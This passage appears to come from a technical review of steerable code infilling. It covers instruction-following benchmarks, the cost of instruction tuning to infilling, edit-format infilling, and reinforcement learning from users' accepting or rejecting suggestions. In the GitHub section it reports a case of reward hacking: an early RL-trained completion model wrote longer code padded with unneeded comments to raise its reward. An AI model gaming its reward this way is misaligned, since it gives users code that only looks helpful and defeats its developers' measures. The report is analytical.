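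In one task, the original instruction was to check whether a balance is less than zero, and the new one was to check whether it is greater than zero. The base DeepSeek-Coder wrote `if balance < 0:`, as the rest of the function suggests, while the IFIM version wrote `if balance > 0:`. Two of the researchers judged whether each infill followed the new instruction. The share of infills that followed it rose from 54.4% for the base model to 80.9% with IFIM. This increase is the strongest evidence that IFIM teaches a model to follow instructions.

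The developers also cite the original unit tests, which an infill should fail if it follows a conflicting instruction. The base model's pass rate fell from 84.6% to 59.6%, and the IFIM model's from 93.6% to 56.7%. But if 80.9% of infills followed the new instruction and 56.7% passed the old tests, at least 37.6% did both. Either many of the new instructions didn't conflict much with the original behavior, or the tests were too weak to detect the change.

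This doesn't undermine the comparison between the models, since both received the same instructions. If both handled the harmless ones well, the gap on the conflicting ones would be wider than 26 points. But a model that prioritizes the instruction will also follow a mistaken one, so a programmer who types "greater" instead of "less" is more likely to get the wrong comparison from the IFIM model.

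### Function, length and style

GPT-4.1 wrote both the training and test instructions, using the same prompt, to describe code that already existed. For example, "Check if the length of the word is 1" nearly translates the missing line. A programmer who hasn't written the line yet may be less precise. IFIM was therefore also tested on 100 instructions written by human developers, and the gains held. They also held for models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The test with human-written instructions makes it less likely that IFIM works only with GPT-4.1's phrasing, though 100 tasks are too few to measure the size of the benefit very precisely.

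These instructions specify what the code should do, not how long it should be or how it should be written. They can still help with length indirectly, because a model asked to check one condition may be less likely to add a second, and a clear description may help it stop when the infill is complete. But pass@1 doesn't show whether the instructions helped in this way, since an infill with needless code can still pass, and one that fails may have continued too long or may contain a mistake.

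IFIM's short training gaps could also make a model stop too early when several lines are missing. Erfanian and colleagues found this problem in a model fine-tuned mostly on single-line gaps. IFIM's training gaps have at most three lines, and its HumanEval test has gaps of one line, so that test can't show whether the problem occurs with longer gaps.

The repository tasks come from more realistic code, but the test settings limit what we can learn from them. The model could generate at most 128 tokens, about 14 lines at the average length of a missing HumanEval line. A longer solution could not pass, and the limit also cut off infills that would have run on too long. Keeping only 20 lines on either side also removes imports and definitions that the missing code may need. An instruction may then help by supplying facts from the rest of the file, which is useful but different from stating a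 preference.

*Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* covers requests such as asking for three lines, or for a loop instead of a condition, which test control more directly. IFIM's instruction field would accept either a description of what the code does or a request like "one line, no comments", but its training instructions give a model no practice in following such a request.

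## Asking for a set number of lines or a given kind of code

Programmers can easily ask for three lines of code, and a program can easily check the result. *C³-Bench* (2026), the benchmark in *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM*, is the most direct test of whether models follow such requests when they fill a gap. Of its 2,195 Python tasks, 909 specify how much code to write, and the other 1,286 specify an approach, such as a particular algorithm. Most models did badly on the tasks that specify an amount, but fine-tuning on similar requests helped a great deal.

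### Requests about scale

The researchers took programs from HumanEval and SAFIM, parsed them into syntax trees and removed pieces of various sizes. They also removed some runs of three to five lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a short instruction for each gap, giving the scale of the missing code.

| Request | Tasks | Average length of the original code |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a line | 97 | 9 tokens |
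| A number of complete lines | 467 | 102 tokens |
| One `if`, `for` or `while` block | 345 | 34 tokens |

An average of 102 tokens is a lot for three to five lines, so some requests are probably for more.

In one task, the prefix is a data analysis script that ends with `for train_index, test_index in tscv.split(selected_features):`. The suffix fits a different statistical model to the same data. The instruction is "Just Complete the for statement block in the prefix code." The original loop trains a linear regression on each split of the data and prints its error. To follow the instruction, a model must write the body of the loop and stop, without adding even a useful line after the loop, such as one that averages the errors.

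A program scores the infill without running the code. It counts lines for requests about length and parses the infill for requests about blocks.

### Requests about the approach

For the other tasks, four language models rewrote the missing code in several ways, and the researchers kept the versions that passed the unit tests. More than half of the cases have three versions for the same prefix and suffix. The researchers wrote the instructions for these tasks by hand.

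One example is a program that looks for two separate paths through a labyrinth, which may share only their first and last points. The missing function finds a single path, and there are three possible instructions:

- Use depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before backing up, and keep track of the route in a list.
- Use depth-first search, but with a function that calls itself.
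- Use breadth-first search, which explores all routes one step at a time.

A model must write three different functions for the same gap, so guessing what the original author wrote won't work for all three. The published breadth-first answer would crash because it names its function `BFS_get_path` while the suffix calls `DFS_get_path`. The mistake may be only in the printed example, since the researchers report testing every version.

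Scoring starts with unit tests, which check whether the code works. If it does, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges whether it follows the instruction. Its verdicts agreed with those of senior Python developers 98% of the time.

### Obedience before and after fine-tuning

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first 1,000 training examples, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct imitated them to produce 200,000 more from Python code on GitHub. Qwen rarely follows requests for a set amount of code, but it could still produce training data for them because it only had to pick out a piece of existing code and describe it, which is easier than writing code to match a request.

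The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and for some of the other models. The last column gives the share of all implementation tasks for which the code both works and follows the instruction.

| Model | Scale requests obeyed | Implementation tasks: code works | Works and follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 3.6% | 34.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, official instruct | 8.0% | 22.9% | 0.7% |
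| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned on requests | 66.8% | 39.7% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 32B, base | 5.2% | 58.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 32B, official instruct | 16.9% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on requests | 80.7% | 62.0% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0% | 70.7% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 20.2% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 24.1% | 65.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | 68.8% | 60.9% |
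| o1 (December 2024) | 59.6% | 72.1% | 62.9% |

Following scale requests is a different skill from writing working code. The fine-tuned 1.5B model followed more scale requests than o1, but its code worked only about half as often. Gemini 2.0 Flash was nearly the best at writing working code but among the worst at following scale requests.

Fine-tuning mainly improved how often the models followed instructions. The fine-tuned 32B model's rate of following instructions about how much code to write was 64 points higher than the official instruction-tuned version's and 76 points higher than the base model's. Its share of working code was only 12 and 4 points higher, respectively. On the implementation tasks, 85% of its working answers followed the instruction, close to o1's 87%, compared with 58% for the official instruction-tuned version and 67% for the base model.

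The researchers also tested five models on the implementation tasks without the instructions. The models followed the intended approach much less often than with the instructions, but their code worked about as often. IFIM's instructions, by contrast, also raised the share of code that worked.

The fine-tuning lowered scores on some ordinary infilling tests. The 32B model's exact-match rate on chunks of code in CrossCodeLongEval fell from 57.3% for the base model to 47.6%, and its score on SAFIM's library calls fell from 77.7% to 68.3%. Its scores on SAFIM's blocks and on RepoEval barely changed.

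### How much the scale score can prove

The main weakness of the scale tasks is that they have no unit tests, so three lines that do nothing would probably score as well as three useful ones. In the data analysis example, even the original loop mistakenly prints a description of a Python function instead of the number of the current split.

The fine-tuned 32B model's answers met 80.7% of scale requests. If those answers worked 62% of the time, as its answers to the implementation tasks did, between 43% and 62% of them would both meet the request and work. The researchers could have narrowed this range by running the unit tests that come with many of the original programs.

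The requested scale is also always that of the original code, so a model that recovered this code without using the instruction would score 100%. The research on predicting length showed that the context often reveals much of this information. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning where to stop, regardless of the request. Removing the instructions from the scale tasks would show how much, but the researchers did this only for the implementation tasks. Fine-tuning on the same code without instructions would be another useful control, which *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) included for IFIM.

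This also makes the base model's 5.2% surprisingly low. Wu and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen base model passed 59% of HumanEval's multi-line gaps without any instruction. Working code can have the wrong number of lines, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Differences in the prompts may explain some of this. Base models received their usual infilling markers, while the other models received a chat prompt with a field for the instruction. The main text and appendices don't make clear whether the base models' input also included the instruction. If it didn't, 5.2% is only how often the model's output matched the instruction by chance.

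The implementation tasks suggest that the base model used the instructions. A model that ignored them would write the same code for all three versions of a gap and could match only one. More than half of the cases came in these groups of three, so such a model could follow the instruction in at most about two thirds of its working answers, and only if it got every other case right. The base model's share was 67%, which is hard to reach without using the instructions, though a lenient judge could also have produced it.

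The official instruct model certainly received the request, so its rise from 16.9% to 80.7% is the safer comparison. But the chat prompt may have hurt that model's performance, since other researchers got much better infilling from official Qwen instruct models when they used the ordinary markers.

Finally, the training and test requests are very similar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the scale instructions in the test and the examples that guided the training data. The researchers removed training examples that shared a run of ten tokens with the test, but the scale instructions average only eight tokens, so this filter would miss most repeated instructions. A repeated instruction such as "complete the for block" doesn't reveal the answer, but it means the model is tested on familiar wording. It is unclear how well the model would handle "keep it short" or "about three lines".

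### Newer models as coding agents

Except for the fine-tuned ones, the models in these results all date from March 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer models comes from coding agents, which build whole projects instead of filling gaps. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 100 projects, each with a series of about seven requests, along with constraints on how to carry them out. GLM-5.2 met the most constraints, at 80.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 met 78.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 71.0%.

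Numerical limits, such as keeping each file between 200 and 500 lines or writing exactly four comment lines in each, were among the constraints that the agents broke most often. An agent can run a command to count lines, so difficulty with counting can't be the whole explanation. The limits also continue to apply across requests, so an agent can meet one and then break it by adding a feature. Filling a single gap avoids this problem, so newer models may obey a request for three lines better than these results suggest.

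### Why models miss a requested length

Researchers have studied length requests much more in ordinary text. For *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for answers of between 16 and 8,192 words. If $d$ is the relative error, negative when the answer is too short, the score for an exact request is

$$100\,e^{5d} \text{ if } d < 0, \qquad 100\,e^{-2d} \text{ if } d \ge 0.$$

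An answer that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82. When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. The models did much better when the number was only an upper limit, with 19 scoring above 90. GPT-4o scored 49 on exact requests and 97 on upper limits.

A programmer whose infilling suggestions are too long may be happy with "at most three lines", which is probably easier for a model to follow than "exactly three lines". But an empty infill would also satisfy an upper limit, so a test of such requests would have to check that the code works too.

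Models miss exact lengths partly because they misjudge how much they have written. In *LIFEBench*, one model asked for the word count of its own answer repeated the number in the request, even when the answer had a different length. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had three small models estimate the lengths of their own summaries, and the errors grew as the summaries got longer.

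Xiao and colleagues paused the model at the end of each sentence and inserted the length so far. When Qwen3-8B summarized government reports, this raised the share of summaries with exactly the requested number of sentences from 36% to 79%, with only a slight drop in quality. A code editor could do the same after each line.

Counting is unlikely to be the obstacle when a user asks for three to five lines. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters counted the items in lists of up to 20 almost perfectly. A model may also encode the correct count but still give the wrong answer. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered correctly at most 25% of the time for some list lengths, although a simple probe could read the correct count from its hidden states at least 75% of the time at every length.

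Hidden states also contain a rough estimate of how much text remains. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer. On school math problems, its predictions for Llama 3.1 8B were off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. At nine tokens a line, 37 tokens is about four lines of code, so an estimate this rough would be little use when a user asks for exactly three lines. However, the math answers were longer than most infills, and the errors might be smaller for short code.

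Training a model to count words doesn't necessarily make it better at following length requests. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models only to count the words in a text, and this hardly changed how well they followed such requests. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers close to the requested length worked much better. On requests for up to 4,000 words, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's *LIFEBench* score from 54 to 71, and also training the model to count the words in its own answers raised the score to 81.

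Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the right length lowered the same model's score to 30, whereas fine-tuning on examples had worked very well for code. *LARFT* suggests that long examples dominated the training and that correct examples alone don't show a model what is wrong with a near miss. Examples may have been enough for code because they were much shorter and the syntax marks clearly where a block ends.

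## What general instruction tuning does to infilling

The official instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder did badly in IFIM's tests and rarely followed C³-Bench's instructions about how much code to write, even though they were trained to do what users ask. Most of their training examples are questions with complete answers, and a complete answer usually doesn't belong in a gap.

### Why a good chat answer makes a bad infill

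In a chat, a good answer makes sense on its own. It may open with an explanation, and the code is often a whole function. The right infill for the `area` function is only `a = w * h`, which depends on the lines around it. A model tuned for chat may write more than that. The table shows what happens when an editor inserts the output between `def area(w, h):` and `return a`.

| What the model writes | What goes wrong |
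|---|---|
| `def area(w, h):` and `a = w * h` | The first of the two headers has no body, so the file doesn't run |
| `a = w * h` and `return a` | The function has a second `return a`, which never runs |
| "Here is the missing line:" and `a = w * h` | The sentence isn't valid Python |
| `a = w * h`, `return a` and the start of a new function | The suffix's `return a` becomes part of the new function |

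GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that chat models have similar problems in practice. They insert code at the wrong position, repeat the prefix and overwrite the suffix, so GitHub trained a specialized model on synthetic infilling examples. Chi and colleagues show an infill by GPT-4o mini that ends with `balance < 0:`. The suffix begins with the same text, so the joined code repeats it and doesn't run.

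### The instruction-tuning tax

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, from June 2026, measures the damage to infilling by comparing the base and official instruction-tuned versions of four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and three of DeepSeek-Coder. Both versions of each model received the ordinary infilling markers, so a chat prompt can't explain the differences.

Two of the tests were HumanEval's single-line gaps and SAFIM. The researchers built the third from ClassEval, a set of 100 handwritten Python classes. This third test has 2,557 gaps, and the model must reproduce each missing line exactly. The table shows the base version's score, then the tuned version's.

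| Model | HumanEval | SAFIM | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 43.4% → 61.9% | 39.6% → 40.2% | 74.9% → 67.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0% → 61.9% | 48.0% → 46.4% | 79.9% → 74.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 73.3% → 54.9% | 62.9% → 55.3% | 82.5% → 78.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0% → 70.3% | 69.7% → 57.4% | 84.2% → 80.1% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 62.0% → 24.1% | 47.5% → 26.8% | 72.9% → 70.9% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 67.8% → 47.0% | 60.3% → 23.6% | 78.3% → 77.5% |
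| DeepSeek 33B | 68.0% → 70.6% | 64.3% → 11.0% | 79.9% → 79.5% |

The tuned version did worse at infilling in 18 of the 21 comparisons. It did better at writing code from a description in all 14 comparisons, gaining 4 to 28 points on whole ClassEval methods and 1 to 7 points on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use many libraries. The researchers call the loss in infilling a tax on these gains.

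DeepSeek-Coder's losses on HumanEval are doubtful. The paper's task-by-task comparison contradicts the 6.7B model's loss, as noted earlier, and also the 1.3B model's. The tuned 1.3B model solved 103 tasks that the base version failed and failed 48 that the base version solved. That would be a gain of about 5 points, but the table lists a loss of 38.

On SAFIM, the task-by-task comparison confirms DeepSeek-Coder's losses. The tuned 33B model passed only 11% of the tasks, but it can't have lost the ability to infill, because it reproduced ClassEval's missing lines about as often as the base model did. It may still write the right code on SAFIM and then add to it, since about half of the gaps are whole blocks, where it is harder to tell where to stop. The researchers also warn that their cleanup of the outputs may have missed some formatting errors.

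Two of them sorted samples of 50 failed infills by hand. The table shows how many contained extra or redundant code.

| Model and test | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, HumanEval | 10% | 48% |
| Qwen 7B, SAFIM | 22% | 22% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, HumanEval | 42% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SAFIM | 10% | 58% |

An automatic count over all infills shows the same pattern for DeepSeek-Coder. About 1% of the base models' infills contained a function or class definition, compared with 13% to 17% of the tuned models'.

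The paper also concludes that failed infills contain very little code, but its figures can't all be right. For the base DeepSeek 6.7B, it reports that code makes up 94% of the tokens in an average infill and 4% in an average failed one. More than a third of that model's infills failed, so the average across all infills could be at most about 64%.

The researchers suggest that tuned models rely more on written descriptions and less on the surrounding code. They also mention that further training can overwrite earlier skills, possibly including what a model learned about the infilling markers. The comparison between official versions can't separate these causes, because the developers haven't published their training data.

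For a more controlled test, the researchers tuned the base Qwen 7B themselves on open data from the Magicoder project, first on 75,000 coding questions with answers, then on another 110,000. They tested the model after 12 different amounts of training. After training on 5% of the first set, it already solved 82% of HumanEval's ordinary problems when given them as chat requests.

Infilling suffered much less than in the official version. After all the training, the average over the three infilling tests was about 2 points below the base model's, compared with 5 points below for the official version. The SAFIM score swung between 37% and 51% during the second set, so a 2-point change could be noise. The drop is clearer on ClassEval, where all 12 models scored below the base model, the last by almost 3 points.

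The amount of training may explain part of the difference. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), Qwen's developers tuned it on tens of millions of rough examples, then millions of better ones. They also mixed in a small share of infilling examples to preserve the model's ability to handle long inputs. This may be why Qwen lost less than DeepSeek-Coder on SAFIM, though the 32B model still lost 12 points.

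### Lost ability or the wrong prompt?

Most people use tuned models through a chat prompt, which can make infilling even worse. *From Completion to Editing* tested the same 32B Qwen model on SAFIM with three wordings of a chat request for the missing code, and reports the best of the three results. The table combines its figures with the tuned model's score from the tax study.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Prompt | SAFIM |
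|---|---|---|
| Base | Infilling markers | 70.0% |
| Official instruct | Infilling markers | 57.4% |
| Official instruct | Chat request for the missing code | 38.5% |
| Official instruct | Chat request for an edit | 54.4% |

The tuned model scores 31 points below the base model when prompted with a chat request for the missing code, and 12 or 13 points below when prompted with the markers. About 60% of this model's loss therefore comes from the prompt, though the split is rough because the two papers may weight the parts of SAFIM differently. The remaining 12 or 13 points are an upper limit on how much ability the model lost, since a habit of adding extra code would also lower the score.

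Chi and colleagues provide further evidence that the ability is still there. The overlap method described earlier raised the same tuned model's pass rate on random spans from 17% to 56%. But with the same prompt layout, Gemini 1.5 Pro's pass rate fell from 62% to 56%.

Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Ahmad and colleagues gave base and instruction-tuned Qwen models the same infilling training, and the instruction-tuned ones scored 1 to 4 points higher on SAFIM's Python tasks, so general instruction tuning had done no lasting harm. But the million training examples may have been enough to reteach a lost skill, so this doesn't prove that the models had kept it through instruction tuning.

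### Returning an edit instead of a bare middle

Search-and-replace infilling, which *From Completion to Editing* introduced in January 2026, takes advantage of chat habits. The software puts a comment where the missing code belongs. The model first copies the lines around the comment into a search block, then writes the same lines again in a replace block, with the missing code filled in. For the `area` function, it looks like this:

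| File the model receives | Search block | Replace block |
|---|---|---|
| `def area(w, h):` | `def area(w, h):` | `def area(w, h):` |
| `/* MIDDLE CODE TO COMPLETE */` | `/* MIDDLE CODE TO COMPLETE */` | `a = w * h` |
| `return a` | `return a` | `return a` |

The editor finds the search block in the file and puts the replace block in its place. Repeating the prefix and suffix would ruin a bare infill, but in this format the correct answer includes them.

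The model can also fix mistakes near the gap, which a model that returns only the middle cannot do. If the header were `def area(w, g):`, the replace block could change `g` to `h`. The researchers limit changes to a window of ten lines around the comment.

Many chat models infill better in this format without extra training. On SAFIM, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 60.0% to 73.7%, which closed most of the gap to its base version's 79.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 72.0% to 74.4%, so the format matters less for some stronger models. But Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 62.8% to 19.8%. Gemini models often copied the search block inaccurately or left out the comment that marks the gap.

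### Training on edits

The researchers trained their own models from base versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, using 20,000 edits, 60,000 general coding questions with answers, and 100 safety examples. Two fifths of the edits filled in whole function bodies, and the rest were evenly split between blocks, single lines and random spans. Because the researchers didn't start from the official tuned models, the experiment shows whether a model can learn chat and infilling together, but not whether training on edits can repair a finished chat model.

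The table shows results for the 32B models. The first three rows give exact matches with the original code, and the last two are mostly or entirely based on running the code.

| Test | Base, infilling markers | Official instruct, edit prompt | Trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval | 57.1% | 44.4% | 57.6% |
| RepoEval | 51.6% | 44.8% | 54.4% |
| CrossCodeLongEval | 36.8% | 25.9% | 37.1% |
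| ExecRepoBench | 25.7% | 46.0% | 61.6% |
| SAFIM | 70.0% | 54.4% | 69.9% |

According to the paper, the trained model beats the base model on all five tests, but the two are level on SAFIM. The average rises from 48.2% to 56.1%, almost entirely because of ExecRepoBench, a test on whole code projects. Without it, the gain is less than one point.

The base models' scores on ExecRepoBench are suspicious because they stay between 17% and 26% from the smallest model to one 64 times as large, while scores on the other tests rise steeply. Something other than coding ability, perhaps a failure to stop generating, may be keeping them low. The safer conclusion is that the 32B model learned to chat without losing its ability to infill.

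Smaller models lost some infilling ability. On SAFIM, the 7B model's score fell from 61.2% for the base version to 57.0% after training on edits, and the 0.5B model's fell from 35.0% to 25.3%. Copying code exactly while changing one part of it seems to be hard for them.

To check whether the format mattered, the researchers trained three more 32B models on the same 20,000 gaps. Each learned to answer a chat request with just the missing code, and the wording of the request differed for each model. All three infilled worse on average than the model trained on edits. They also got worse at general coding, while the edit-trained model did not. The researchers suspect that training on fragments makes a model more likely to write fragments elsewhere.

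Like the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, they attribute the advantage of edits to the resemblance between edits and code changes in the pretraining data. In a test on 1,000 gaps, the base model's perplexity on the missing code was 3.9 with the edit prompt and between 5.0 and 6.2 with the chat prompts. This supports their explanation only weakly, because a base model has had no chat training and any chat request would probably be unfamiliar to it.

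The edit-trained model also shows how much scores depend on the prompt. It passed only 9.8% of SAFIM when given a chat request for the missing code, 60 points less than with an edit prompt. The model was the same in both cases, so we can infer almost nothing from the low score about its ability to write the code.

### The cost in time

For models of the same size, the reported inference time for edits is nearly the same as for ordinary infilling. This is surprising because an edit contains the surrounding code twice. At nine tokens a line, copying ten lines twice adds about 180 tokens to an infill that may need only nine tokens.

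The base models may have kept generating past the end of the missing code and used up the time they saved, since both methods had a limit of 256 tokens. The reported times are also averages in minutes for whole benchmarks. A programmer cares about the wait for one suggestion, and the model can't start on the missing code until it has finished the search block. Measurements in an editor would show whether this takes longer than the few hundred milliseconds available.

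### Following a request while infilling

Behavior learned in instruction tuning can carry over to edits. In a security test, direct requests for harmful output succeeded every time against the base Qwen model with infilling markers, but only 14% of the time against the official tuned model with an edit prompt. The edit-trained model also kept its general coding ability, so it can presumably still handle ordinary requests.

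An edit prompt is a chat message, so a programmer could add "one line, no comments" to it, but the researchers didn't test this. They measured whether infills matched the original code or passed its tests, and didn't score length or style separately. The tax study counted extra code, which is related to length, but its prompts didn't specify a length either. The official models' results on C³-Bench show that being able to add a request to the prompt isn't enough to control the infill.

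### What makes the difference

The form of the training examples seems to matter more than the code in them. Training on the Magicoder data, which consists of questions with complete answers, slightly weakened Qwen's infilling. IFIM took some of its code from the first Magicoder set, OSS-Instruct, but its examples are gaps to fill with instructions, and training on them did not weaken infilling.

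General instruction tuning is therefore most likely to hurt infilling when nearly all of its examples have standalone answers. It can be harmless, or even help, when enough of the examples require the model to fit code between a prefix and a suffix and the editor later uses the same format. It is unclear how many are enough. Infilling tasks made up a quarter of the examples in the edit-trained model's data, and the 32B model kept its infilling skill. They made up only a "small part" of the data for the official Qwen models, most of which got worse at infilling. Neither study trained one base model on several mixtures, which would show how much of this is due to the share of infilling examples.

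## Reinforcement learning and preference training on completions

The 2022 proposal had two parts, instruction following and human feedback. Code editors collect huge amounts of feedback as their users accept or reject suggestions. Unlike the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, a programmer who accepts a suggestion is judging code for their own file.

Such feedback can improve a model's default length, but the limit on satisfying everyone with the same prefix and suffix remains.

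### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts and suggests the user's next change. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company began in 2025 to train the Tab model on users' reactions.

They explain the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

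$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The break-even point is 25%, and Cursor could move it to any threshold $t$ by setting the reward to $1 - t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one.

The training uses a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If $x$ is the state of the user's code, $y$ the model's output and $R$ the reward, the model's parameters move in the direction

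$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

Cursor uses reinforcement learning to raise the probability of suggestions that users accepted and lower the probability of those they rejected. Each update requires outputs from the current model, so the existing data is out of date once the model changes. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to its users, collects their reactions and updates it again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. DPO would be harder to apply because it needs two answers to the same prompt, and an editor normally shows only one.

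The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accept about as many suggestions as before, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, but see fewer bad ones. If the old accept rate was 30%, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the suggestions became shorter or longer. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there, but they don't give the formula.

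The reward formula strongly affects the length the model learns to write. Suppose again that 60% of programmers want the one-line version of `area` and 40% want the six-line version with input checks. Under the simplified reward, the short version gets an average reward of 0.35 and the long one gets 0.15, so the model learns to write the short one. If we multiply both the reward and the penalty by the number of lines, the short version still gets 0.35, but the long one gets $6 \times 0.15 = 0.90$. The model would then learn to write the long version for everyone, even though most programmers want the short one.

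Whether a user accepts or rejects an infill is also a crude signal. They may reject it because it is wrong, because it is too long, or because they had already started typing something else, and the reward is the same in all three cases.

Augment Code has used similar data. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, November 2024) reported that learning from how developers normally use their editor improved the company's completion model as much as doubling its size would have. In a later breakdown by Augment Code, reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate by 1.3%, while giving the model the user's recent edits raised it by 2.6%. The comparison is rough because the two changes came at different stages of the model's development, but it fits the argument that information about the user can improve completions more than further training on the same input.

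RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent* describes an open version of the method, which trains a small Qwen model on whether users accept or reject completions in the Continue plug-in, or on labels from another language model.

### Why a reward can favor short or long suggestions

According to GitHub, its original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. To see why, suppose each line independently has a 90% chance of being what the user wants, and the user accepts a suggestion only if every line is right. The user would then accept 90% of one-line suggestions but only about 35% of ten-line suggestions.

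| Lines in the suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Accepted lines per suggestion, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 59% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 12% | 2.4 |

A model would get the highest acceptance rate by always writing one line and the most accepted code by always writing about ten, regardless of how much code belongs in the gap. At about ten lines, users would reject nearly two thirds of its suggestions.

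GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the user's code, so suggestions that users accept and then delete count for less. In the last stage of training its newer completion model, GitHub used reinforcement learning to reward code that was valid, matched the project's style, stayed on task, and saved the user effort. GitHub doesn't say whether the reward included users' accepts and rejects.

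An early version of this training erred in the opposite direction, making the model write longer completions with too many comments. GitHub describes this as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its measured reward in a way the designers didn't want. GitHub doesn't explain which part of the reward caused this, but comments are an easy way to raise a reward because they can make code look more helpful without any risk of breaking it.

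The remedy was a set of "comment guardrails" that penalize unnecessary commentary. These are more precise than a length penalty because they don't penalize a long infill if the extra lines are useful code. However, they set one default for everyone, so a programmer who likes plenty of comments may get fewer than they want.

With the finished model, the number of accepted and retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If GitHub showed the same number of suggestions as before, each accepted suggestion contributed about 7% more retained text, so the higher acceptance rate didn't come from shorter suggestions. But the figures cover the whole update, which also cut latency by 35%. Some of the gain may come from speed, since users accept fewer suggestions when they wait longer. GitHub doesn't report the effect of the guardrails separately.

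Windsurf, another code editor, lets users influence this trade-off. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* reports 25% to 75% more accepted code from an update with a feature called "variable aggression". According to a summary on daily.dev, the developers used reinforcement learning to make the model predict more code at the same acceptance rate, and users can choose between cautious suggestions and bolder, multi-line ones. Plushcap's summary, also titled *Windsurf Tab v2*, reports 54% more characters per prediction.

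This is the closest any of these products comes to a length request. Choosing a cautious setting gives the software information that isn't in the prefix or suffix. But the setting describes a general preference, and the same user may want one line in one gap and a whole loop in the next.

### Length bias in RLHF

RLHF has a familiar problem in chat models, which is that it makes answers longer. People tend to rate longer answers as more thorough, so the reward model learns to associate length with quality, and the language model gets a higher score by writing more.

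Even a small bias of this kind can have a large effect. In the best solution to the RLHF objective, a reward of $r$ multiplies an answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reward model is indifferent between infills except that it adds $\gamma$ for every sentence. The probability of an infill with $n$ sentences then becomes

$$\pi(n) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(n)\, e^{\gamma n / \beta}.$$

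The earlier model stops with probability 0.3 at every sentence boundary, so its infills average 3.3 sentences. Each further sentence now multiplies an infill's probability by $0.7\,e^{\gamma/\beta}$ instead of 0.7.

| Bias per sentence, $\gamma/\beta$ | Chance of stopping at each boundary | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.43 | 2.3 sentences |
| 0 | 0.30 | 3.3 sentences |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 6.9 sentences |

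Once the bias reaches about 0.36, the factor is 1 and the chance of stopping falls to zero, so every infill would run to the end of the token budget. Training doesn't usually reach the exact optimum, but the calculation shows how a reward that slightly favors longer text could create the failure that RLHF was supposed to fix. A slight bias toward shorter text would make the model stop too early.

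Length can also make it hard to tell what a training method has achieved. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a November 2026 paper on step-by-step reasoning models, a new reward scheme improved accuracy but also raised one model's average answer length from 1,208 tokens to 3,275. The researchers note that separating the two effects would require a comparison with answers of equal length or with a baseline trained for longer. The rewards in this experiment came from checking the answers, not from human feedback.

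*DLER* (2025) describes two common ways to control length in such models, which are adding a penalty that grows with the length of the answer and giving no reward to an answer that passes a fixed limit. Both can lead a model to produce shorter but less accurate answers. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) tries to prevent this by comparing several answers to the same question and centering their length penalties on zero, so that the group's total reward rises only when accuracy improves, not when every answer gets shorter. When too few of the answers are correct, the method reverses the penalty to encourage longer reasoning.

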